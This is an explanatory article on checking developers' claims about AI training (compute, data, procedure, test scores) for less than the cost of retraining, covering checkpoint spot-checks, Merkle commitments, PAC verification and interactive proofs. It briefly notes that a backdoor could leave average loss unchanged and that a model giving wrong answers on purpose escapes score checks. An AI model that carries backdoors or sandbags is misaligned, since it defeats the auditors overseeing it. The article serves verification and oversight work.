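# Verifying how an AI model was trained for less than the cost of training it

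## Training claims and the cost of checking them

Verifying how a developer trained an AI model means checking the developer's claims about how much computing the training took, what data and procedure it used, and how well the model performs. The obvious check, training the model again and comparing the results, costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models. Researchers in machine learning and cryptography are therefore looking for checks that cost a small fraction of the original run.

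Outsiders currently mostly trust what developers say about how they trained their models. Some laws impose duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but enforcement relies on developers' own reports, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* notes that companies are disclosing less and less about training. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of models, had to infer the training compute of Claude 3 Opus from its test scores.

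### How training works

A language model is a very long formula for predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its weights, or parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. It is a useful example throughout because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives enough detail about its training.

Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of text, uses the current weights w to predict each next token, and computes the loss L(w), a number that is high when the predictions are bad. Calculus then gives the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

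w' = w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of each update. For a single weight w = 3, with a loss of (w − 1)² and η = 0.1, the gradient is 4, so the new weight is 2.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Meta's run updated 405 billion weights at each step, using batches that grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens. Those batch sizes and the total token count imply roughly 1.1 million steps.

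Repeating a training step requires the optimizer state as well as the weights and the batch. An optimizer is a rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights. Meta used one called AdamW, whose state consists of a running average of each weight's past gradients and another of their squares. AdamW uses both averages to scale the next change. Pseudorandom numbers set the starting weights and shuffle the data. The generator that produces them starts from a number called the random seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

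A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that if the optimizer keeps state between steps, the checkpoint should include that state too. Developers save checkpoints anyway so that they can resume training after hardware failures. One Meta training run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period.

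Meta's run over 15.6 trillion tokens of general text was pre-training. Post-training is the training that follows, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant. Meta did six rounds of post-training. Each round began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, followed by direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

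### Five kinds of claim

A training claim is a statement about a model's training or about the performance that resulted. Such claims fall into five kinds, and Meta's paper has an example of each:

- Compute used: pre-training took 3.8×10²⁵ floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications (FLOP for short).
- Data used: the final mix was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.
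- Data not used: the high-quality data for the last phase of pre-training contained no training sets from commonly used benchmarks, which are standard tests.
- Procedure and objective: AdamW minimized the error in next-token prediction, with a stated schedule of learning rates, and the post-training described above followed.
- Performance: the finished model scores 96.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

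Other authors classify training claims a little differently. Shavit's list has compute, data, hyperparameters (the settings of the run), benchmark performance, and combinations of these, such as a rule that a model given more than X operations of a certain kind of training must not exceed score Y. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) adds the software environment and the start and end times of the run. It puts test results under a separate heading, "release claims", and binds every claim to one exact model file with a digital signature. The signature identifies the file a claim is about but doesn't establish that the claim is true.

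Tan and colleagues' separate heading reflects a real difference between performance claims and claims about compute, data and procedure. Anyone who can query the finished model can test a performance claim. The other claims are about the training process, and different processes could have produced the same weights. In a trivial example from Shavit, a developer presents fully trained weights as a random starting point and says that no training has happened yet. A checker could reject this story only because random weights do not look like trained ones. Subtler false histories are harder to dismiss, so checking the process usually requires some record of it.

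Claims that a developer did not use certain data are the hardest to check. A checker may be able to confirm that a dataset was used by finding its effects, but confirming that it was not used requires accounting for everything the model was trained on, including any training the developer left out of its records. Performance claims often depend on such exclusions. When Meta's researchers added the GSM8K training set to the last phase of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, its score on held-back GSM8K questions rose by 24.0%, though the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of a model's ability if the developer trained it on the benchmark's training questions.

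A claim also has to be specific about what it covers before anyone can check it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, reportedly cost about $6 million to train. According to the AI Index, critics replied that the true figure was far higher when salaries, hardware purchases and research were included. Both sides could be right, since they were counting different costs. Meta's figure of 3.8×10²⁵ operations is also partial, covering only pre-training.

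### Prover, verifier and commitments

The literature takes the terms "prover" and "verifier" from cryptography. The prover is the party making the claim, usually the developer, and it may lie. The verifier is the auditor, regulator or customer who checks the claim, with fewer resources than the prover. For claims about the training process, the prover typically hands over a training transcript containing the data, code, settings, seeds and checkpoints. A spoof is a false transcript that passes the verifier's tests.

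A good protocol has two properties, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, define for claims about data:

- Completeness: if the prover is honest, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- Soundness: if the prover reports a dataset other than the true one, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever computationally feasible strategy the prover uses to construct the lie.

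Completeness and soundness are of little use alone, since a verifier who accepts everybody has perfect completeness and one who rejects everybody has perfect soundness. Soundness is hard to prove mainly because it must hold whatever strategy a dishonest prover uses. Choi and colleagues concede that nobody can yet prove it for ordinary deep learning, so they list the attacks they can think of and show that their tests defeat them. They also assume that a prover will lie only when it expects to get away with it, so a good chance of detection can deter lying even when detection isn't certain.

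Several protocols need the prover to fix its story early. The tool for this is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short string, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. If the prover publishes the hash of a dataset today and shows the dataset to an auditor next year, the auditor recomputes the hash and knows that the file is the same. The published hash is a commitment: it pins the data down without revealing them. (Where an outsider could guess the contents, the prover mixes in a secret random string before hashing.)

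If the prover hashes a whole dataset at once, the auditor needs all of it to check any of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The prover hashes each item, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that an item belongs to the tree, the prover supplies the item and the one neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens, cut into sequences of 8,192, make about 1.9 billion items. A tree over them has 31 levels, so checking any one sequence against the root requires 31 neighbouring hashes, about a kilobyte.

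A commitment only stops the prover from changing the data later, and does not show whether the prover ever trained on that data.

### What a verifier can save, and what it has to trust

Compute gets the most attention, but a verifier may be short of other resources. It may have few labelled samples (test questions with known answers), which cost money when experts have to write them. It may also be limited in storage or in how many queries it can send the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights takes about 810 gigabytes. A copy for every training step would take about 900 petabytes, nearly four times the capacity of the 240-petabyte storage system Meta used for pre-training. In their design, the prover keeps the weights from the last hundred steps, which take 81 terabytes, and recomputes older ones from sparser checkpoints.

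Using less of these resources often requires trusting something else. In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the verifier sees the raw data and the weights, so the prover has to trust it with trade secrets. Shavit proposes keeping the secrets inside a cluster of chips that is cut off from outside networks and that both sides trust to run the checks faithfully. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use cryptography to hide the secrets from the verifier, but they also want an auditor's device on the cables between the prover's machines, because otherwise all the evidence would come from the prover. Any of these arrangements may work between a company and its own regulator, but two rival governments would find it harder to agree on whose chips to trust.

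### The price of a full rerun

Full retraining is the baseline that every cheaper method has to beat, and a short count of operations gives its size. In the forward pass, which produces the predictions, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token: 2 operations. The backward pass, which produces the gradient, does about twice that work, because it needs one multiplication and addition to carry the error back to the previous layer and another to find how the loss depends on the weight itself: 4 operations. Together:

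compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation and applies it to a range of open models. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 6 × (405×10⁹) × (15.6×10¹²) ≈ 3.8×10²⁵, which matches Meta's own figure. This match shows little more than that Meta's numbers are consistent with each other. Anyone can count the parameters in the released weights, but the token count comes from Meta's own report. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, the parameter count should include only the active ones. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active, so counting all of them would overstate its compute about thirtyfold.

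To estimate the cost of a training run from its number of operations, Epoch AI divides the operations by the speed the chips actually reach and multiplies the resulting chip-hours by an hourly price. Meta reports about 400 trillion operations per second on each of 16,384 H100 chips. At that speed, the run would take 26 million chip-hours, or 67 days with every chip running. Renting the chips would cost $50 million to $58 million at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the range Epoch AI used for a later model.

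Published estimates are higher. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a range of $60 million to $120 million, and the AI Index estimates $170 million based on cloud rental prices. The estimates differ partly because their methods differ. One of Epoch AI's approaches, for example, adds up hardware depreciation and electricity instead of using rental prices. A rerun would be expensive by any of these estimates.

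The largest training run known to Epoch AI in 2026 produced xAI's Grok 4, using about 5×10²⁶ operations at an estimated cost of $490 million. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that reran every training run would have to spend as much on compute as all the developers combined.

Even a verifier who could afford to rerun the training would not get the same weights. Chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can vary between runs, so tiny differences appear and grow over later steps. Requiring an exact match will therefore reject honest provers, while allowing a tolerance gives dishonest provers some room to cheat. The recipe can also change during training. Meta changed its data mix several times during pre-training, so a verifier would need a log of those changes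 to repeat the run. Shavit adds that developers will not want to hand over their data and weights, and that a clever spoof might pass even a complete rerun.

### Spot checks

If the prover has saved checkpoints, the verifier can replay parts of the run. It loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded batch, and compares the outcome with the next checkpoint. Suppose there is a checkpoint for every step and the verifier replays each step with probability p. A false step escapes with probability 1 − p. If the record contains k false steps and the choices are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

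probability of catching the prover = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share of steps replayed | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 100 false steps | 460 false steps | Replay cost, if the full run cost $60–120 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 37% | $60,000–120,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% | $0.6–1.2 million |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | $6–12 million |

In the 1% row, the verifier uses a hundredth of the original compute and is nearly sure to catch a prover who falsified 460 steps. In a run of 1.1 million steps, that is about 0.04%, or one step in 2,400. A prover who falsifies only one step has a 99% chance of getting away with it, and a single step can contain a lot of data. Late in Meta's run, each step took in 16 million tokens, more than a hundred books' worth of text.

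The position of the false steps also matters. Meta lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 40 million tokens of pre-training, while giving extra weight to its best data. At 16 million tokens a batch, that is three steps, and checking a random 1% of all steps would have only about a 3% chance of catching a lie about all three. The verifier should therefore always replay those three steps, which takes very little compute, and sample the rest.

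The formula leans on some assumptions that a prover will try to break:

- The verifier has to choose its steps after the prover has committed to the whole transcript. Otherwise the prover can make the chosen steps honest and fake the others.
- Replay has to recognize a false step when it meets one, in spite of the tolerance for hardware noise.
- k has to count independent chances of detection. With a checkpoint only every thousand steps, the verifier replays whole segments, and 460 false steps in a row can sit inside one segment. The chance of catching them at p = 1% is then 1%, where the table promises 99%.

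A training run that appears in no transcript has no steps to sample, so Shavit proposes sampling chips instead. Each chip would occasionally log a hash of the weights in its memory, and inspectors would check a random selection of chips. For an owner of 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to make about 770 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. A run the size of GPT-3, about thirty times smaller, would require 24,300 inspections a year because it occupies fewer chips and leaves fewer traces.

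Choi and colleagues respond to the weakness against small lies by running statistical tests, which take less compute than replay, on every segment. They then replay only the segments that look suspicious, using as little as 1.3% of the original compute. They aim to catch spoofs that change a substantial fraction of the declared dataset, and still expect to miss those that change only a few data points.

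## PAC verification of a model's quality

Replaying training steps checks how a developer trained a model, but a hospital that buys a diagnostic model may only want to know whether the model is about as good as it could be. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to check this with less data than it takes to train a good model. They call it PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard mathematical theory of learning from examples.

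### What the verifier wants to know

Suppose the seller's model h predicts from a patient's test results x whether the patient has a disease (y = 1) or not (y = 0). Patients come from a probability distribution D that the verifier does not know. The loss L(h) is now simply the probability that h gets a random patient wrong. The theory compares h with a class H, which is a fixed set of possible models, such as all decision trees of a certain size. L(H) is the lowest loss that any model in H can reach. The verifier wants a model that satisfies

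L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

If the best tree misdiagnoses 12% of patients and ε is 0.02, any model that misdiagnoses at most 14% is acceptable. This is agnostic learning, which does not assume that H contains an accurate model.

Each party has its own source of data. In the simplest case both draw random labelled examples from D, and the verifier draws far fewer. The two exchange messages, and at the end the verifier either outputs a model or rejects. Completeness and soundness now take this form:

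- Completeness: with an honest prover, the verifier outputs a model satisfying the inequality with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs a model that violates the inequality with probability at most δ.

Soundness has to hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Hash commitments don't meet this requirement, since a powerful enough prover could break the hash. Goldwasser and colleagues also want the honest prover to be efficient, so that a real company could run the protocol.

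### Why the agnostic case is hard

Learning needs more data when the class of models is more flexible. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, d, the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. For example, models that predict disease whenever a single blood marker is at or above some cutoff can give one point either label. Given two points, they can never label the lower one 1 and the higher one 0, so d = 1. A class with a large d can fit almost any pattern in a small dataset, including accidental ones, so a good fit means little until there is a lot of data. Agnostic learning needs on the order of d/ε² examples.

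Checking is easy in the realizable case, where some model in H makes no errors. L(H) is zero, so the verifier only has to confirm that h's error rate is at most ε. It tests h on random examples and accepts if h gets at most a fraction 0.9ε of them wrong. This takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, however large d is. For ε = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives about 60,000 examples. Learning takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, which is 20 million if d is a million. The verifier is checking one absolute score, which the next section covers.

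Now suppose that h misdiagnoses 15% of patients and nobody knows how well the best model in H could do. The verifier can measure the 15% as easily as before. But 15% might be the lowest error rate anyone can achieve with these blood tests, or H might contain a model that errs on only 5%. A seller who did a poor job, or who is keeping the better model for another customer, will not say so. The verifier needs evidence that no model in H does much better than h, and H may contain more models than anyone could try.

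### A certificate for one threshold

Goldwasser and colleagues first show how a prover can supply such evidence for the blood-marker models. Scale the marker x to lie between 0 and 1, and let H contain every increasing threshold, meaning every rule that predicts disease when x is at or above some cutoff t. The prover names two numbers a ≤ b, which define two groups of patients:

- A: patients below a who have the disease.
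- B: patients at or above b who do not have it.

No threshold t can correctly classify patients in both groups. If t is below a, the rule predicts disease for everyone at or above a and gets all of B wrong. If t is at or above a, it predicts no disease for everyone below a and gets all of A wrong. So if A and B each make up a share ℓ of all patients, every threshold has a loss of at least ℓ. The pair (a, b) is a certificate of loss, and the verifier can check it by counting how many random patients fall into each group.

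For example, suppose marker levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the disease affects 10% of patients below 0.5 and 90% of those above. The best cutoff is 0.5, with a loss of 10%. An honest prover sends that cutoff and the certificate a = b = 0.5, for which A and B each contain 5% of all patients. Among 10,000 random patients, the verifier should find about 1,000 misdiagnosed, 500 in each group, give or take a few dozen. The verifier can then conclude that the model's loss is about 10% and that no cutoff has a loss below about 5%.

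The certificate proves only half of the true minimum loss, and in this example no other choice of a and b proves more. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an honest prover can always certify half, so the verifier gets a weaker guarantee than it wanted, L(h) ≤ 2L(H) + ε. The verifier can still catch a bad model. A prover who offers the cutoff 0.9, which has a loss of 42%, would need to certify about 21%. No choice of a and b allows this, because the smaller group never exceeds 5% of patients. With a = b = 0.9, for example, group A contains 41% of patients but group B only 1%.

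For a single threshold, PAC verification is pointless in practice, because the verifier needs about as many examples as it would to find a good threshold by itself.

### From one threshold to many

The saving appears when there are many thresholds. Say the hospital uses d different blood tests, each patient takes one of them, and each test has its own cutoff. The VC dimension of this class is d. A certificate is now a list of d pairs of groups, with a claimed share of patients for each group. Measuring every share separately would take at least on the order of d examples, because with fewer, most groups would contain no sampled patients.

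The verifier can instead use identity testing, a statistical method for checking whether samples come from a fully specified distribution. The certificate specifies such a distribution, since it gives the share of patients in each of the 2d groups and, by subtraction, the share in none of them. The simplest version of the test counts the pairs of sampled patients who belong to the same group. Suppose the prover claims that there are 20,000 groups of equal size. A sample of 1,000 patients contains about 500,000 pairs, and any two patients share a group with probability 1/20,000, so about 25 pairs should match. If half of the groups are empty and the others are twice the claimed size, about 50 pairs will match. The verifier can detect this even though its sample includes no one from at least 95% of the groups. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so the sample only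 has to grow with the square root of the number of groups.

In this way the verifier needs about √d examples, while learning needs about d. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without a prover, even estimating how well the class can do takes nearly d examples, as does learning with the looser factor-of-two guarantee. In their protocol, the honest prover needs on the order of d³ examples, far more than learning requires.

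*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) removed the factor of two for unions of d intervals, which are models that predict 1 inside any of d ranges and 0 elsewhere. The prover cuts the line into d/ε pieces of equal probability and sends the verifier a simplified version of the data in which each piece is reduced to a single point. The verifier checks this version with identity testing. It no longer needs a certificate of loss because it can work out the best model from the simplified data.

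*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) shows that identity testing is closely tied to PAC verification in general, not only in these examples. In its protocol, the prover sends a complete description of a distribution D′, which it claims is D, and the best model for D′. The verifier only needs to check that every model in H has nearly the same loss under D′ and D, because then the best model under D′ is also close to the best under D. This condition is weaker than full equality, and a test for it gives a verification protocol. Conversely, a certain type of verification protocol gives an identity test, so known limits on testing are also limits on verification.

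For unions of intervals, this link reduces the verifier's sample size to the order of √d/ε². The table uses ε = 0.1 in each formula and ignores constant factors, so only the rough sizes are meaningful.

| d | Learning: d/ε² | Goldwasser and colleagues: √d·log d/ε⁶ | Mutreja and Shafer: √d/ε^2.5 | Bun and colleagues: √d/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 920 million | 32,000 | 10,000 |
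| 1 million | 100 million | 14 billion | 320,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 180 billion | 3.2 million | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 100 trillion | 28 trillion | 320 million | 100 million |

The original protocol saves no examples until d reaches roughly a hundred billion, although its authors believed that the ε⁶ could be improved to ε². The later protocols save many examples at ordinary sizes. Progress beyond one dimension has been slower. For unions of k rectangles, Bun and colleagues' verifier needs about k^(6/7) times a power of log k examples. With a million rectangles in the plane, the k^(6/7) factor gives about a sevenfold saving, but the logarithmic factor more than cancels it.

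### Hiding questions with known answers

A prover can also have a better kind of data. For example, a laboratory may be able to test any combination of conditions, while the auditor has only randomly collected cases. Choosing an input x and learning its label f(x) is called a query. Goldwasser and colleagues use a prover with query access to verify a broad class of functions that, under a widely held assumption, nobody can learn efficiently from random examples.

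Inputs are now strings of n bits. A parity is a function that indicates whether a fixed subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ parities, and in a Fourier-sparse function only a few of the weights are nonzero. The verifier can estimate the weight of any one parity from random examples, but it cannot do this for all 2ⁿ, so it has to find out which ones have large weights. The 1989 Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds them by making queries.

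The prover could simply run the algorithm and send a list of the heavy parities. Extra entries on the list would do no harm, since the verifier would find that their weights are close to zero. Leaving one out would spoil the model, and the verifier would have no way to notice. So the verifier runs the algorithm itself and has the prover answer the queries, having planted some whose answers it knows:

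1. The verifier draws a handful of random labelled examples and secretly picks one of the n bit positions.
2. It flips that bit in each example, forms the set of all strings it can make by adding the flipped examples together bit by bit (without carrying), and sends the prover a scrambled description of the set.
3. The prover takes every string in the set, flips each of the n bits in turn, and returns the label of every result.
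4. Among the results are the verifier's original examples, with the secret bit flipped back. The verifier compares the prover's labels for these with its own and rejects if any of them differ.
5. If they all agree, it uses the full set of answers to compute a list of candidate parities.

The prover cannot tell which answers the verifier can check. A few lies don't affect the result, because the algorithm takes majority votes over many answers. Let θ be the smallest weight that counts as heavy. If the prover lies about more than θ/4 of the answers for some bit position, the verifier catches it with probability at least θ/(4n) in each round. For n = 100 and θ = 0.1, this bound is one in 4,000, so the verifier needs about 17,000 rounds to reduce its risk of error to 5%. Each round uses 26 labelled examples, for a total of about 450,000. The honest prover has to label 6.7 billion strings in every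 round, which is feasible when a query means running a program but infeasible when it means running an experiment.

Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, made the verifier's sample size independent of n. Their verifier divides the parities at random into enough groups that each probably holds at most one heavy parity. It can estimate the largest weight in a group without knowing which parity has it, and the prover then names that parity. If the prover names the wrong one, that parity's weight will not match the estimate.

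They also generalized the planted question. When a verifier wants to make Q queries, it can hide one example with a known label at a random place among them. A prover who lies about even one query is then caught with probability 1/Q, so about Q repetitions make detection likely. This works only if the verifier can fix its queries in advance and each one, taken alone, looks like a random example.

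Some of the savings are modest. For functions that depend on only k of the n input bits, the verifier needs fewer examples by a factor of log n, which is about 20 when n is a million. For a class of shallow logic circuits, the protocol guarantees only that the model's error is at most the best possible error times a factor that grows with a power of log n.

### How much a verifier can save

Mutreja and Shafer prove that, for every class H, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² random labelled examples when inputs and labels can follow any distribution. They take d equally likely points that H can label in every possible way and compare two cases. In the first, the labels are coin flips, so no model does better than 50% error. In the second, each point has one label that is slightly more likely than the other, and some model in H reaches an error of 50% − ε. The verifier has to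 tell these cases apart, or it will accept a useless model in the second. A single example of each point can't reveal the slight bias, and repeats only start to appear after about √d examples. The prover can't help, because the verifier could generate by itself everything that an honest prover would send in the coin-flip case.

So verification can reduce the number of examples at most quadratically. If learning takes a million examples because d is large, verification takes at least about a thousand, ignoring constants and ε.

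For some classes of models, verifying takes almost as many examples as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one such class from a set of about d² points and a random collection of models, each of which predicts 0 on exactly half of the points. If every true label is 1, each model is wrong on its own half, and the best model is the one whose half has the lowest total probability. To confirm that a model is close to the best, the verifier must learn a lot about how likely each point is. This takes on the order of d examples, and learning takes only slightly more.

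The number of samples a verifier needs can also depend on whether the claim is that a property holds or that it is far from holding. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) studies claims about a dataset with k possible values. The verifier needs about √k samples to check a proof that all the values are equally likely, but only a fixed number, however large k is, to check a proof that they are far from equally likely. A data seller is more likely to want the second proof, because buyers have little use for uniform noise. These results concern data, not models, but they suggest that when a claim takes many samples to verify, a related claim that serves the buyer just as well may take fewer.

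### Deep networks

Thresholds, intervals and parities are much simpler than the models that regulators worry about, but one of Gur and colleagues' protocols covers deep networks in principle. It works for any class of circuits of reasonable size, which includes neural networks whose weights have limited precision. The verifier mixes a few labelled examples into a large set of unlabelled ones and asks the prover to label the whole set and name the best model for it. The verifier then checks the prover's labels against the ones it already has. Finally, the two run a general-purpose interactive proof, a method for checking a long computation quickly, to establish that no model in the class fits the set much better than the one the prover named.

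For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 590 labelled examples, whatever the size of the network. This does not contradict Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound, because the protocol also needs unlabelled examples, whose number grows with d, and because it assumes that each input has one fixed label. In the lower-bound argument, the same input can have different labels on different draws.

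The obstacle is that an honest prover has to compare every network in the class to show that none does better. At 16 bits each, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B can take about 2^(6.5 trillion) settings. Developers cannot search them all, so they use gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to end up near the best possible network. An honest developer therefore has no grounds for claiming that L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

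Mutreja and Shafer replace L(H) with the average loss that a named algorithm would reach, so the prover only has to show that its model is about as good as that algorithm's usual output. Their protocol covers algorithms that use data only through statistical queries, which are requests for the average of some quantity over the whole population. Gradient descent qualifies if each step uses the average gradient. The verifier runs the algorithm using averages supplied by the prover, which it checks with an identity test. The saving requires the quantities in each batch of queries to divide the population into few groups. The gradients of a large network don't meet this condition because they differ on almost every input.

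The method in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) needs neither the condition nor any conversation between developer and verifier. The developer publishes the model along with the answers to all k queries that the algorithm made. Anyone can later rerun the algorithm with those answers in place of data to recover every query, then check all the answers against their own sample. If the answers pass, the model is valid for that user's population, even if the developer trained it on a different one. For example, a hospital in Lagos could check whether a model trained on patients in Boston is valid for its own patients.

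The user needs a sample that grows with log k, where k is the number of queries, while the best learning algorithms need one that grows with √k. For a million queries, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000. This is because the developer chooses each query after seeing earlier answers, and so may fit chance patterns in its own data. The user's sample had no influence on the queries, so the user can test them all with a single batch.

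This saves data but not computation, since the user has to go through the whole algorithm again. The certificate would also be enormous for a large model. If every coordinate of every gradient counts as a query, a run like Meta's, with 405 billion weights and 1.1 million steps, makes about 4.5×10¹⁷ queries. At two bytes per answer, the certificate would fill 900 petabytes, as much as a copy of the weights from every step. Ngo and Kim also prove that for a broad family of protocols based on statistical queries, verifying a class of dimension d takes a number of queries exponential in √d, so that family offers no general way to keep the verifier's computation small.

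Verifying narrower claims can take less computation. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies PAC verification to estimates of how much each piece of training data influenced a model's predictions. The prover runs the evaluations needed to judge the estimate, and the verifier repeats a few of them chosen at random. This reduces the verifier's work from on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations to about 1/ε², or from 1,000 to 100 for ε = 0.1.

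### Two competing provers

An auditor can do much better by bringing in a rival of the developer. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives the verifier two provers and assumes that at least one is honest. The verifier must decide which of two models is more accurate, and can run the models but not look inside them. The paper's example is two models that predict how proteins interact, where finding the true answer for one case means making the proteins and imaging them under an electron microscope.

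The verifier picks random test cases and sends them to both provers, who report the true answer and both models' predictions for each. If the reports agree, they must be right, because one prover is honest. If they differ, the verifier checks one disputed value and from then on believes the prover who got it right. A verifier working alone would need on the order of 10,000 experiments to compare two error rates to within one percentage point. With one untrusted prover it would need about 100, hidden among the prover's cases, and with two provers it needs at most one.

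The provers still have to run experiments, though far fewer if the verifier accepts a slightly looser comparison. Comparing two nearly perfect models, with error rates of, say, one and two in a million, is harder because random cases would almost never show a difference. Canetti and colleagues have a protocol for this that also takes one check by the verifier, but a prover with no prior knowledge of the models needs time exponential in the input length. They prove that no general method can avoid this exponential time.

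The guarantees depend on the assumption that one prover is honest. Two developers with a shared interest in hiding a flaw could give the same false answers, and the verifier would have no dispute to check. The authors expect the guarantees will often still hold when both provers are self-interested but want opposite outcomes, which is closer to the position of two firms bidding for one contract. The method also only ranks the two models, so the better one may still be far from the best available.

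### Certifying quality and certifying procedure

PAC verification checks how good a model is, unlike most of the methods in the sections that follow. Cryptographers have long studied delegated computation, in which a customer checks that a contractor ran a given program correctly on a given input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this would not protect the buyer of a model, because the seller may have run the program correctly on skewed data, or training may have got stuck at a poor solution even with good data. A proof of correct execution would be valid in both cases, but PAC verification would reject the model.

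A seller with a good model passes PAC verification even if it trained the model on stolen medical records or used ten times the compute it declared. Of the five kinds of training claim, the method can therefore check only claims about performance.

Even on performance, the guarantee is narrower than it may sound:

- It is relative to H. Being close to the best threshold means little if a decision tree would halve the errors, and a seller has every reason to propose a weak class. The auditor should choose H.
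- It protects only against models that are worse than claimed. A model that is much better than claimed satisfies the inequality easily, so the method is no help to a regulator who suspects a developer of understating what a model can do.
- It is an average over D. The auditor needs examples from the population where people will use the model, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single population of that sort. A hidden backdoor that changes the model's behaviour on one input in a billion would leave L(h) almost unchanged.

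PAC verification mostly saves labelled examples, while the main expense in checking a frontier model is computation. It suits problems where labels are expensive and the models are simple. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using it to check certain scientific studies with less new data than a full replication would take. An auditor can measure how well a large language model does on a given test, but none of these protocols gives an affordable way to confirm that the developer could not have done much better.

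## Checking a claimed test score with fewer evaluations

Developers usually claim a score, such as 90% on some set of tasks, rather than near-optimality within a class of models. A verifier who can run the model can check a score without help by drawing random tasks, marking the model's answers and taking the average. Suppose the verifier wants to accept the claim if the true score is within 1 percentage point of 90% and reject it if the true score is more than 3 points away, with either verdict acceptable in between. The gap g between these limits is 0.02. An average of m right-or-wrong marks typically differs from the true score by up to 1/(2√m), so reducing the error to g/2 takes about 1/g² tasks, or 2,500.

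Evaluating the answers takes little work when a program can mark them, but a lot when a doctor has to judge each one or when each task takes an AI agent hours. At half an hour of expert time per answer, 2,500 answers take 1,250 hours. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the verifier can leave most of this work to the prover and evaluate only about 1/g tasks itself. For g = 0.02, that is 50 tasks, or 25 hours.

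### Rechecking some of the marks

The simplest version is a spot check:

1. The prover fixes the model, and both sides agree on the marking rules.
2. The verifier draws about 1/g² random tasks (2,500) and sends them to the prover.
3. The prover runs the model on all of them and returns a mark for each.
4. The verifier averages the marks and rejects if the average is more than 2 points from the claimed score.
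5. The verifier picks about 1/g of the tasks at random (50), evaluates them itself, and rejects if any mark differs from the prover's.

Suppose the true score is 86%. The model gets about 2,150 tasks right, so to report 90% the prover must mark 100 wrong answers as right. Each recheck has a 4% chance of finding one of these, and 50 rechecks catch the prover with probability 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. A more careful prover would report 88%, the lowest average that passes, which needs only 50 false marks and lowers the chance of being caught to 64%. Dozens of rechecks will probably find a false mark if at least 2% of the marks are false, whereas measuring a rate to within 2 points takes thousands of tasks.

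These figures ignore constants, which matter here. With the constants in Couteau and colleagues' analysis, limiting the risk of error to 5% takes about 88,000 evaluations by the prover and 740 by the verifier. A verifier working alone would need about 18,000. The verifier therefore runs about 25 times fewer evaluations than it would alone, but the prover runs several times more than that verifier would have.

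Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better. A verifier that makes far fewer than 1/g evaluations would probably miss every false mark. The two parties together need on the order of 1/g² evaluations, because otherwise a verifier could run both sides of the protocol itself and estimate an average from fewer marks than such an estimate requires.

The same check works for any rate, such as the share of harmful answers. Comparing two groups' success rates takes four such checks, which must be more precise if one group is rare. Unlike PAC verification, the method also catches a prover who understates a score, who would have to mark right answers as wrong. The method cannot detect a model that gives wrong answers on purpose.

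### Sending a total instead of every mark

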